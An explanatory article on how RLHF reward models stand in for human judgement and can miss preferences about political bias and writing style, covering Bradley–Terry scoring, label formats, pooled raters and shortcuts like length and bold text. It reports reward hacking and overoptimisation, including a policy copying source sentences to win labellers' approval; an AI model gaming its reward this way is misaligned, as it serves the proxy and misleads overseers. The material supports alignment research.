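# Why a learned reward model can miss human preferences about bias and style

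## How a reward model stands in for human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of what it writes. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model, called the policy, then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat among the systems trained this way.

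The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what matters, which is people's considered judgement. A common worry is that proxies track large differences and miss small ones, which in writing include a slight political slant and stiff prose.

A user asks a chatbot whether stricter gun control would reduce deaths. One answer gives the evidence for one side and dismisses the other. A second is fair but flat, with a bulleted list for each side. A third is just as fair, but it also explains where and why researchers disagree, and it is well written. Suppose a reward model scores the slanted answer −1.5, the flat one 1.0 and the well-written one 1.05, while nine in ten readers would choose the well-written answer over the flat one. The model penalizes the slant but gives almost no credit for the better prose. These numbers are invented to illustrate what the formulas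 do.

### From judgements to a score

RLHF starts from a model that can already write. Developers give it a prompt, generate two or more answers and ask a person which is best. They ask for a choice because people score answers inconsistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried scores from 1 to 10 but gave them up because two good labellers would use the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's output changed. However, Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer only has to be better than the others shown, and all of them may be poor.

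People cannot judge everything the policy writes during training, so a reward model scores the rest. In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the policy wrote two million continuations per run, while 5,000 human choices were enough for a style task. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of a text into a single number.

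What links that number to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it in a few lines. Give every answer a positive strength, and let the chance that answer A beats answer B be A's share of their combined strength. Then write each strength as e raised to a score r. The share becomes a function of the gap between the scores:

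P(A beats B, given x) = e^r(x, A) / (e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

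In the gun-control example, the reward gap of 2.5 between the flat and the slanted answer corresponds to a 92% chance that a person prefers the flat one. The gap of 0.05 between the well-written and the flat answer corresponds to a 51% chance that a person prefers the well-written one. That second gap would have to be about 2.2 to match readers who prefer the well-written answer nine times in ten.

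Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

averaged over all the pairs in the data, where "chosen" is the answer that the person picked and "rejected" is the other one. If the person chose the flat answer over the slanted one, the loss is 0.08. Had the person chosen the slanted answer, it would be 2.58, and training would push the two scores towards each other. For the well-written answer against the flat one, the loss settles at its lowest when the gap matches the proportion of people who chose each. A gap of 0.05 can therefore mean that the reward model failed to learn a preference that was in the labels. It can also mean that the labellers, perhaps in a hurry, split almost evenly and the reward model learned exactly what they recorded.

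### From a score to a trained policy

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the model that training started from. E is the average over training prompts x and the policy's answers y. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y for prompt x. The number β, zero or above, sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

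Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, the labellers judged only style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, their policy produced strings of repeated words that scored well but made no sense.

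A coding error showed the separate effects of the reward and the penalty. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the error flipped the sign of the reward, which should have produced gibberish. But it also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the policy still stayed close to natural language. The labellers' instructions had told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, which the flipped reward now favoured. While the researchers slept, the policy soon came to write only explicit text, in fluent English.

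The objective has a known optimal policy, which Ziegler and colleagues use to check their results. This policy gives each answer its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.5, it multiplies the odds of the flat answer against the slanted one by about 148, but the odds of the well-written answer against the flat one by only 1.1. If the starting model wrote nine flat answers for every well-written one, the optimal policy would still write about eight for every one. A smaller β would increase the preference for the well-written answer, but it would also amplify the effect of every error in the scores.

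### Three kinds of reward

An ordinary reward model is a preference classifier, although it outputs a score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that fitting the formula above reduces to a standard classification problem. The input is a pair of answers, the two classes are "A preferred" and "B preferred", and the loss is the usual one for classifiers. The model can learn anything that influences people's choices, including good prose, as long as the choices in the data reflect it.

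An attribute classifier estimates the probability that a single text has some property, such as being neutral, toxic or polite. Developers then use that probability, or a number derived from it, as the reward. A perfect neutrality classifier would give the flat answer about gun control and the well-written one the same score, since both are neutral. The equal scores would be correct because the classifier measures only neutrality, so developers who also want good prose have to reward it separately.

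A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score or choice. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers. The model must weigh factors such as accuracy, depth and creativity, ignore the order and length of the answers, and briefly explain its reasoning before naming a winner or a tie. Developers can add a criterion for good prose to such a prompt without collecting new labels, but they would have to test whether the judge applies it.

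The line between reward models and attribute classifiers is not sharp. Sun and colleagues also train a classifier on single answers, each labelled only by whether it won or lost its comparison, and use its output as a reward. This classifier has the form of an attribute classifier, with "tends to win" as the attribute.

### What "bias" and "style" mean here

The word "bias" has two meanings in this literature. Bias in the text means that the policy's writing favours a side or shows prejudice against a group. Reward-model bias is a systematic error in scoring, such as rating long answers higher whatever their quality. It can cause bias in the text. If one party's vocabulary earns higher scores, for example, the policy will drift towards that party. But a reward model that overrates length may make the prose worse without adding a political slant, and a reward model with no systematic error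 will still pass on a slant that its labellers share. Casper and colleagues cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, and add that the exact cause is unclear. One possible cause they mention is that OpenAI chose labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers.

Style covers tone, length, format, word choice and register (how formal the language is), and Lambert also counts hedging. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his textbook, he compares two answers to the same question, from one model before and after training on preferences. The training used preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The earlier answer is four paragraphs of plain prose. The later one is much longer and presents similar information in numbered and bulleted lists with bold labels. Lambert considers such changes more than cosmetic because he thinks style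 is "intertwined with what the information is".

On political subjects, wording can carry bias. For example, choosing between "gun control", "gun safety" and "gun rights" also means taking a side. A reward model that is insensitive to wording can therefore miss both the style and the bias of an answer.

### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues trained programs on Atari games and simulated robots rather than on text. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. From about 900 such choices, made in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a ready formula. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did.

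The same paper gives an early example of a reward model that captured only part of the true reward. This happened when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, and the program learned to optimize just that part. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this.

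Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to four language tasks, two of them about style. The policy, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, read a short excerpt from a novel and wrote the next 24 tokens, or word pieces. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. After 5,000 choices per task, labellers preferred the trained policy to the original model on 88% of excerpts for positive tone and 86% for description. A reward model can therefore learn a stylistic preference from little data.

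The researchers also tried an attribute classifier, a model trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. They first used it as a mock human labeller that always selected the continuation it rated more positive, which let them test the method against a standard they knew exactly. With 20,000 to 60,000 mock choices, a reward model trained the policy nearly as well as direct access to the classifier did. They then compared a policy trained on the classifier with one trained on human choices, and labellers preferred the latter on 77% of excerpts.

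That figure supports the worry about proxies, though less than it might seem to. The classifier was trained on reviews, and a positive review is different from a happy turn in a novel, so it was working far from its training data as well as standing in for people. The judges also came from the same pool of labellers whose choices had trained the winning policy. Ziegler and colleagues call that kind of evaluation "perilous" because it cannot show that the labellers' choices reflect what anyone cares about.

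Their other two tasks, both in summarisation, confirmed the warning. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy, but they weren't told to penalise copying. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84% of the time. The researchers disagreed with them. OpenAI explains that copied sentences are quick to check and labellers want to work quickly. Here the reward model predicted the labellers' choices well, but those choices didn't match the quality the researchers had in mind.

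### The argument and the main reply

Put as premises, the case against trusting a reward model with bias and style runs as follows.

1. People judge fairness and good writing by degrees, and their standard depends on the context.
2. The labels, and the reward model that learns from them, keep only part of that standard.
3. Training against the score exploits what the score leaves out.
4. So the policy writes less fairly, or less well, than people wanted.

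Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a single number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms, such as consistency across choices. According to *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, almost none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one. Casper and colleagues likewise consider the difficulty of representing one person's values with a reward function a fundamental limit of RLHF, meaning that no improvement within the method can fully remove it.

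One of the two losses covered by the second premise occurs when people record their judgements. Some interfaces let labellers mark how strongly they prefer an option, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a simple choice before training. Casper and colleagues show how this can favour the option with the lower average rating. In their example, a judge always rates option A at 1, but rates option B at 10 the 40% of the time they notice its merit and at 0 otherwise. A wins most comparisons, although B's average rating is 4. Good prose may well lose out in the same way if hurried labellers notice it only occasionally.

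The other loss occurs in learning. Casper and colleagues note that many different reward models can fit the same correct labels, and some of them rely on a shortcut, a surface feature that merely correlates with good answers in the data. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the Bradley–Terry scores converge on the true ones, up to a constant. But their theorem assumes that a fixed true score exists, that labellers' errors follow a particular distribution, and that the true score varies smoothly with the features the model receives. The argument's second premise is therefore a claim about practice, and better data could make it false for a given task, as may have happened with happy continuations of novels.

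People read the third premise in two ways. On the weak reading, training has little effect on whatever the score omits, so flat prose stays about as flat as it was. On the strong reading, training raises the score at the expense of the omitted quality, so the prose gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, and its usual sign is overoptimisation, where the score rises while the true result falls. The strong reading holds only if some of the answers the policy can produce gain score by giving up quality. Where good prose and high scores go together, training improves both.

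The main reply to the argument is that a proxy only has to rank the policy's outputs correctly, not reproduce people's standard. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model that gets the order right is good enough for choosing the best output, even if the sizes of its scores are wrong. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that during training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, so its mistakes about other texts do no harm until the policy starts to write them.

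Only the order of the scores matters for best-of-n, the practice of drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The imaginary reward model for gun control ranks its three answers correctly, so best-of-n would return the well-written one whenever it was drawn. In training with a KL penalty, the size of the gap between scores also matters, and the trained model gave eight flat answers for every well-written one despite the correct ranking.

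Razin and colleagues prove that the less a reward model's scores vary across the policy's own answers, the longer training must take to achieve a given improvement, however accurately the model ranks those answers. For a policy that writes only flat and well-written answers, shrinking the score gap between the two from 2.2 to 0.05 raises the lower bound on training time about twelvefold. The same theory also gives some support to using proxies. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy whose scores varied more sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did.

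The reward model only has to score texts that the policy produces. This narrows its task, but as training removes the slanted answers, more of the remaining comparisons are between flat and well-written ones, where the example's scores differ by only 0.05.

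## Recording people's judgements of bias and style as labels

The label format that developers choose determines how much of their judgement labellers can record. Labellers may give a yes or no, a grade, a choice between two answers, a choice and how strongly they prefer it, or separate grades for several traits. More detailed labels take longer to give, and labelling is already expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000.

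### Judging one text at a time

The easiest label to collect is a yes or no about a single text, such as a user's thumbs-up or a tick for "neutral". It records whether the text meets a standard, but not by how much. Suppose readers rate the neutrality of three answers at 3.1, 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5 on average, and a developer labels everything above 3 "neutral", so all three get the same label. These labels don't train an attribute classifier to score the third answer above the first, and a policy that trains on the classifier's output gains little reward by improving from 3.1 to 4.9.

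Yes/no labels keep some information about how neutral each answer is if the developer records each reader's own yes or no instead of applying the cut-off to the average. If individual ratings follow a bell curve around those averages with a standard deviation of 1, about 54% of readers will call the first answer neutral, 84% the second and 97% the third. These shares put the answers in the right order, but they rise by 30 percentage points and then by only 13, while the average rating rises by 0.9 each time. Yes/no labels are least informative near the top of the scale, where a developer wants to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

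A graded scale avoids the cut-off, as in a dataset by Hoffmann and colleagues that grades neutrality from 0 to 5. But labellers' standards may drift, as they did for Ziegler and colleagues, and the scale can still be too coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), labellers graded each answer in a pair on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other traits, then said which answer they preferred. When both answers had the same helpfulness grade, labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Better prose may explain some of those preferences, but the figure doesn't separate the reasons.

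Unlike choices between answers, grades record how good each answer is in absolute terms. A reward model trained on grades gives scores on roughly the same scale as the labels, so a developer can tell when every answer to a prompt is poor. On one benchmark, the best model that Wang and colleagues trained on choices gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7, which are hard to interpret on their own.

### Choosing between two answers

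Annotators who choose between answers don't need a shared rating scale, and choosing draws their attention to small differences. Wang and colleagues left out the option "equally good" so that annotators would look harder for a reason to prefer one answer.

The label doesn't record why a person preferred an answer. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. All ten scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then gave the models four measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. The best model reached 0.84. All four measurements can be computed from the text, so the models had evidently not learned some of what mattered when trained on the choices alone.

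Some judgements can't be made by comparing a single pair of answers. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, observe that what equal treatment requires in one case can depend on what happens in other cases. Political bias is often like this. A labeller who reads one harsh answer about a left-wing politician cannot tell whether the policy would be as harsh about a right-wing one.

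Choices also don't record how much a difference matters. The Bradley–Terry model infers a score gap from the share of raters who prefer each response, so the gap measures how much raters agree. If 95% of raters prefer A to B, the fitted gap is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If 60% prefer C to D, it is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. Suppose B is A with a glaring typo, while D describes one party's policy in its opponents' words and many raters fail to notice. The second difference matters more to a developer who wants fair answers, yet its gap is about a seventh of the first. With the KL penalty's β at 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by 19 and the odds of C against D by only 1.5. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the more extreme example of an obvious spelling mistake and dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would reject both, so Bradley–Terry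 would weight them equally.

Developers often don't even know what share of people prefer each response. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain a single judgement per pair, so the reward model has to infer the split from similar pairs. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that repeated comparisons would reveal the missing probabilities but are hard to get from any one user. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, when several people do judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority vote, which makes a 60–40 split look the same as a unanimous one.

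Cleaning the data can remove cases where annotators disagree. Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of tasks on which annotators differed most, and a further 22% on which the average preference rounded to zero, for instance because two annotators slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the discarded tasks are likely to include answers with a subtle slant that only some annotators noticed.

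### What more comparisons cannot recover

Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't show how much each one matters. Whitfill and Slocum prove this by considering two language models that differ on just two prompts. The first model gives the better medical answer, and the second writes the better essay. One developer cares more about the medical answer and another cares more about the essay, but they agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they would record identical choices, however many they made. Any training method that uses only those choices must pick the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong model for one of them.

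Such trade-offs do occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but it ended higher than it began on 27% of the prompts.

Their proof covers choices between answers to the same prompt. Developers could also ask people which of two improvements, on two different prompts, matters more. The reply would still be a choice, and it would supply the missing information, so the limit comes from the question developers usually ask rather than from choices as such. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons in this way determines the underlying scores up to a shift and a change of scale.

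Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labellers how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse answer with the better one, though no money changed hands. Economists call this feedback cardinal because it measures the size of a preference, whereas ordinal feedback gives only the order. The dataset has more than 25,000 of these judgements, and labellers reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. For example, the price was high for replacing an answer that contained only a spreadsheet error, and low for replacing a correct explanation of "nuclear family" with a more formal and informative one.

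The researchers then trained one policy on the prices and another on plain choices. On held-out pairs, the two policies favoured the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. Weighting the pairs by price raised these figures to 56.7% for the policy trained on prices and 52.8% for the other. On pairs where the language model Claude judged the difference to be one of style, the policy trained on prices did worse, favouring the preferred answer 55.6% of the time compared with 66.7% for the other.

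These labellers seem to have cared little about style when they had to weigh it against substance, so a reward model that neglects style may be reproducing their judgements accurately. Richer labels may therefore not produce better prose. However, a judgement of one answer doesn't capture the effect of reading the same stiff prose every day.

### Pooling raters who apply different standards

The examples so far have assumed that raters share a standard, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies raters whose standards differ. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. The usual example is the rater's identity. In the paper's illustration, a chatbot gives advice on college admissions, and most of its users are well off. These users would slightly prefer not to read about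 the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. A few users need the grant badly, but the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

Bradley–Terry training on pooled choices provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the answers it could be compared with.

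For example, suppose that 60% of raters lean left politically and 40% lean right, and that each rates the fairness of three answers about gun control from 0 to 10. One answer uses the left's vocabulary, one uses the right's, and one avoids both.

| Answer | Left-leaning raters (60%) | Right-leaning raters (40%) | Average rating | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left's wording | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.27 |
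| Neutral wording | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.00 |
| Right's wording | 0 | 10 | 4 | −0.27 |

Raters on both sides find the neutral answer nearly perfect. But the developer records only which answer each rater chooses, and left-leaning raters choose their own side's wording over the neutral one, even though they prefer it by only a point. The left's wording wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two answers and gets the highest score. The policy then drifts towards the majority's vocabulary, which most of the raters regard as fair.

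No algorithm can reliably fix this from the choices alone. If two of the ratings changed, so that left-leaning raters gave the neutral answer 1 and right-leaning raters gave the left's wording 8, every choice would stay the same. But the left's wording would now have the highest average, 9.2 against 4.2 for the neutral answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover the order of the average ratings. They also prove that the Bradley–Terry order is correct if raters' departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. Carelessness may well produce such a pattern, but political disagreement tends to concentrate on particular answers.

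Pooling can also favour flat prose. Halpern and colleagues describe a classic criticism of the Borda count, that it ranks a bland option nobody minds above a distinctive one that divides people. Suppose half of the readers rank a distinctive essay first, a flat one second and a clumsy one last, while the other half rank the flat essay first, the clumsy one second and the distinctive one last. The flat essay wins 75% of its comparisons and the distinctive one 50%. These percentages stay the same even if the first half love the distinctive essay and the others only mildly dislike it. A policy trained with a reward model that has learned these labels perfectly will then learn to write flat prose.

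A 60–40 split may mean that raters form two fixed camps, that every rater wavers, or that many see no difference and guess. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, but that two additions to the questionnaire can.

The first addition is to ask the same rater the same question twice. If raters fall into two fixed camps, two different raters disagree 48% of the time, but a rater who answers twice always gives the same answer. If every rater wavers equally, both rates are 48%. The method assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, so raters who remember their first answer will look more settled than they are. The second addition is a "no preference" button, which measures indifference directly. In Flanigan and Si's model, letting people report indecision can also considerably reduce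 the number of questions needed. But tired raters can use the button to avoid making a judgement, which is what Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead propose changing the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score, a method they call distributional preference learning. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. With one of their two variants, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they mixed the two. This drop showed that the mixed labels followed conflicting standards, even though the training data didn't identify which standard each label followed. On political questions, a wide range of scores would mark an answer for people to examine by hand.

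### Recording the strength of a choice

The simplest way to keep some degree in a comparison is to ask how much better the chosen answer is. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes four options: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. Meta built the reply into the loss as a margin m:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

A larger margin makes training push the two scores further apart. Meta compared a small set of margins, from 0 to 1, with a large set, from 0 to 3. The large set raised the reward model's accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%. Accuracy on the pairs closest to a tie fell from 54.5% to 54.3%, and the scores split into two clusters. The large margins helped mainly with differences the model could already detect, so they do little for subtle slant or slightly better prose.

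Wang and colleagues tried multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs with an agreed better answer, this version scored 92.7. The plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and a model trained on the helpfulness grades alone scored 93.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels.

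With both methods, developers have to guess how much more "much better" should count than "better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let the model learn this from the data. The model learns a set of cut-offs along with the scores, and compares the gap between two answers' scores with these cut-offs to work out how likely each rating is. For example, a gap well beyond the highest cut-off makes "much better" the most likely rating. With one 8-billion-parameter model, this method made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for plain Bradley–Terry, and when it scored the worse answer higher, the gap was 87% smaller on average. Its advantage over other methods that use the strength of preferences is less clear. The main version had the best average in seven of twelve combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. On held-out pairs, it predicted the exact rating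 on a seven-level scale 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time.

Kaufmann and colleagues gained much less from annotators' stated strength of preference. In their dataset, four annotators judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. Using those marks raised the reward model's score on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using the agreement among annotators raised it by 3.0 points. Response time, which often tracks strength of preference in simpler choices, didn't help. However, the benchmark only measures how often a reward model picks the right answer. Agreement shows which labels to trust, so it could improve that score without teaching the model how important each preference is.

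The usual objections to graded labels are that they contain noise of this kind and that raters use scales differently. Both problems are real, but they can be reduced. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by that person's standard deviation. Kaufmann and colleagues compare stated strengths only within one annotator's work. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted their training labels by one level to imitate badly calibrated raters. Their average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. Performance also matched the original when they replaced a quarter of the labels at random.

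These corrections account for differences in how people use a scale, but not for differences in their standards. Someone who considers "gun safety" a neutral term will grade it as neutral, and rescaling the grades won't change that judgement.

### Scoring traits separately

With a rubric, raters judge each text separately on several traits, such as accuracy, fairness and clarity. This takes the most work per text, but it keeps separate the reasons that a single choice combines. Each label also shows which question the rater was answering, which removes one source of hidden context. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different guidelines for each.

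A rubric still misses any quality it doesn't list. The five traits that Wang and colleagues used were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. None of them covers political slant or the quality of the prose. Somebody also has to decide how much each trait counts when training needs a single reward. That is true whether the rubric supplies labels or, as in some newer methods, serves as the reward itself. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the extra traits didn't improve overall accuracy. A reward model trained on all five scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 for one trained on helpfulness alone.

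Separate grades for bias and style are useful mainly because developers can change the weights later. If the policy's prose turns out stiff, they can give more weight to the writing grade without going back to the labellers. But a single fairness grade from the 60–40 group of raters would still hide their disagreement about what is fair, unless the developer also recorded who gave it.

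## What reward models learn besides the intended preference

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict the labels. If good answers in the training data also tend to be long or contain lists, the model can predict many labels from length or lists alone. *DynaCF* (2026) lists several stylistic shortcuts in reward models, including length, formatting, confident phrasing and template-like expressions.

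### Why the easier feature wins

Suppose labellers always choose the clearer of two answers and ignore the format. A simple reward model gives an answer c points for being clear and b points for containing a bulleted list. The table shows the score gap for four kinds of training pair.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, with a list | Muddled, in prose | c + b |
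| Clear, in prose | Muddled, in prose | c |
| Clear, with a list | Muddled, with a list | c |
| Clear, in prose | Muddled, with a list | c − b |

If all the pairs are like the first row, the loss depends only on the sum c + b. A model that gives three points for clarity and none for lists has a loss of 0.05 per pair, and so does a model that does the reverse, so training does not favor either one. The remaining rows would separate the two models, especially the last, where rewarding lists gives points to the wrong answer.

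A reward model can learn to reward lists even when people choose the clearer answer, because lists are easier to detect than clarity. Real datasets include pairs where the clearer answer has the list and pairs where the muddled one does, and a model that recognised clarity perfectly would gain nothing in accuracy from rewarding lists. But suppose the clearer answer has the list in 90% of pairs and the muddled one has it in the other 10%, and the model correctly guesses which answer is clearer 75% of the time, whatever the format. The loss is then lowest when a list adds log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 points to the reward and apparent clarity adds log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10.

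This model predicts 90% of the labels correctly. But it scores a muddled list at least 1.10 points higher than clear prose, even when it correctly identifies which is clearer. If it identified the clearer answer 95% of the time, clarity would be worth 2.94 points and the clear prose would usually score higher. A reward model that is better at judging prose therefore relies less on the shortcut. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains length bias similarly, since length is easier to represent in a single score than a nuanced quality such as conciseness.

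### Length

The best-known shortcut is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets where the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. Despite these fairly slight imbalances, the correlations between length and the reward models' scores among answers to the same prompt were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

To find out why reward models favor longer answers, researchers tracked the gap between the two answers' scores in each training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from those pairs. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even in pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. A small number of easy pairs, in which people had preferred the longer answer, may have had an outsized effect on training.

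Researchers in one study replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, while policies trained on the real reward models did so in 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may favour longer answers, so the result doesn't show that people would have found the two kinds of policy equally good.

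Those experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and developers have since devised many corrections for length. The literature now focuses on other shortcuts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists several, including overconfidence, agreement with the user, the position of an answer and redundant whitespace. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even state-of-the-art reward models have such biases.

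### Lists, bold text and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) first compared preferred and rejected answers in four datasets, some labelled by people and some by GPT-4. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with more bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. These preferences were weaker in a dataset for which GPT-4 had graded four qualities separately, including truthfulness, and averaged the grades. This is some evidence that the rubrics described in the previous section help.

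The researchers then removed a given feature from answers that had it and checked which version each model favoured, using 200 pairs per feature. A model that ignored format would favour each version about half the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model favoured the version with the feature, for two generative judges (GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic) and two reward models.

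| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | Skywork-Critic | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 90 | 99 | 96 | 98 |
| List | 76 | 89 | 69 | 51 |
| Emoji | 87 | 97 | 15 | 55 |
| Exclamation mark | 81 | 78 | 29 | 35 |
| Link | 87 | 75 | 65 | 27 |
| Affirmative tone | 89 | 85 | 60 | 29 |

All four reward models strongly favour bold text, but they differ on nearly everything else. FsfairX, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, penalises emojis and exclamation marks. Zhang and colleagues find that FsfairX's preferences match the imbalances in its training data. ArmoRM, which scores several traits of the content separately, is close to neutral on lists and emojis.

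These percentages record which version scored higher, but not by how much. When two versions differ only in bold text, a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 3, so ArmoRM's 98% doesn't show whether bold text could make up for a worse answer. Zhang and colleagues give examples of GPT-4 preferring worse content with better formatting, but they don't give a rate. They also didn't ask people to judge the 200 pairs, so the table doesn't show how far the models differ from readers.

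Their next experiment measured how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favour formatting. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two versions of an answer, it favoured the one with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold text, biased pairs making up 0.7% of the data raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

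The simple model above may explain why so few pairs were enough. The cleaned dataset had no lists, so the added pairs could determine the value of b almost by themselves. In ordinary data, where good and bad answers both contain lists, seven pairs in a thousand would probably have less effect.

### Changing one feature at a time

A correlation between a feature and the score doesn't show that the reward model responds to that feature. If the long answers in a dataset are also more accurate, a reward model that responds only to accuracy will still give them higher scores. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate how much the score would change if an answer gained or lost one feature and stayed the same in every other way. They have GPT-4o rewrite the answer, and then they compare the scores.

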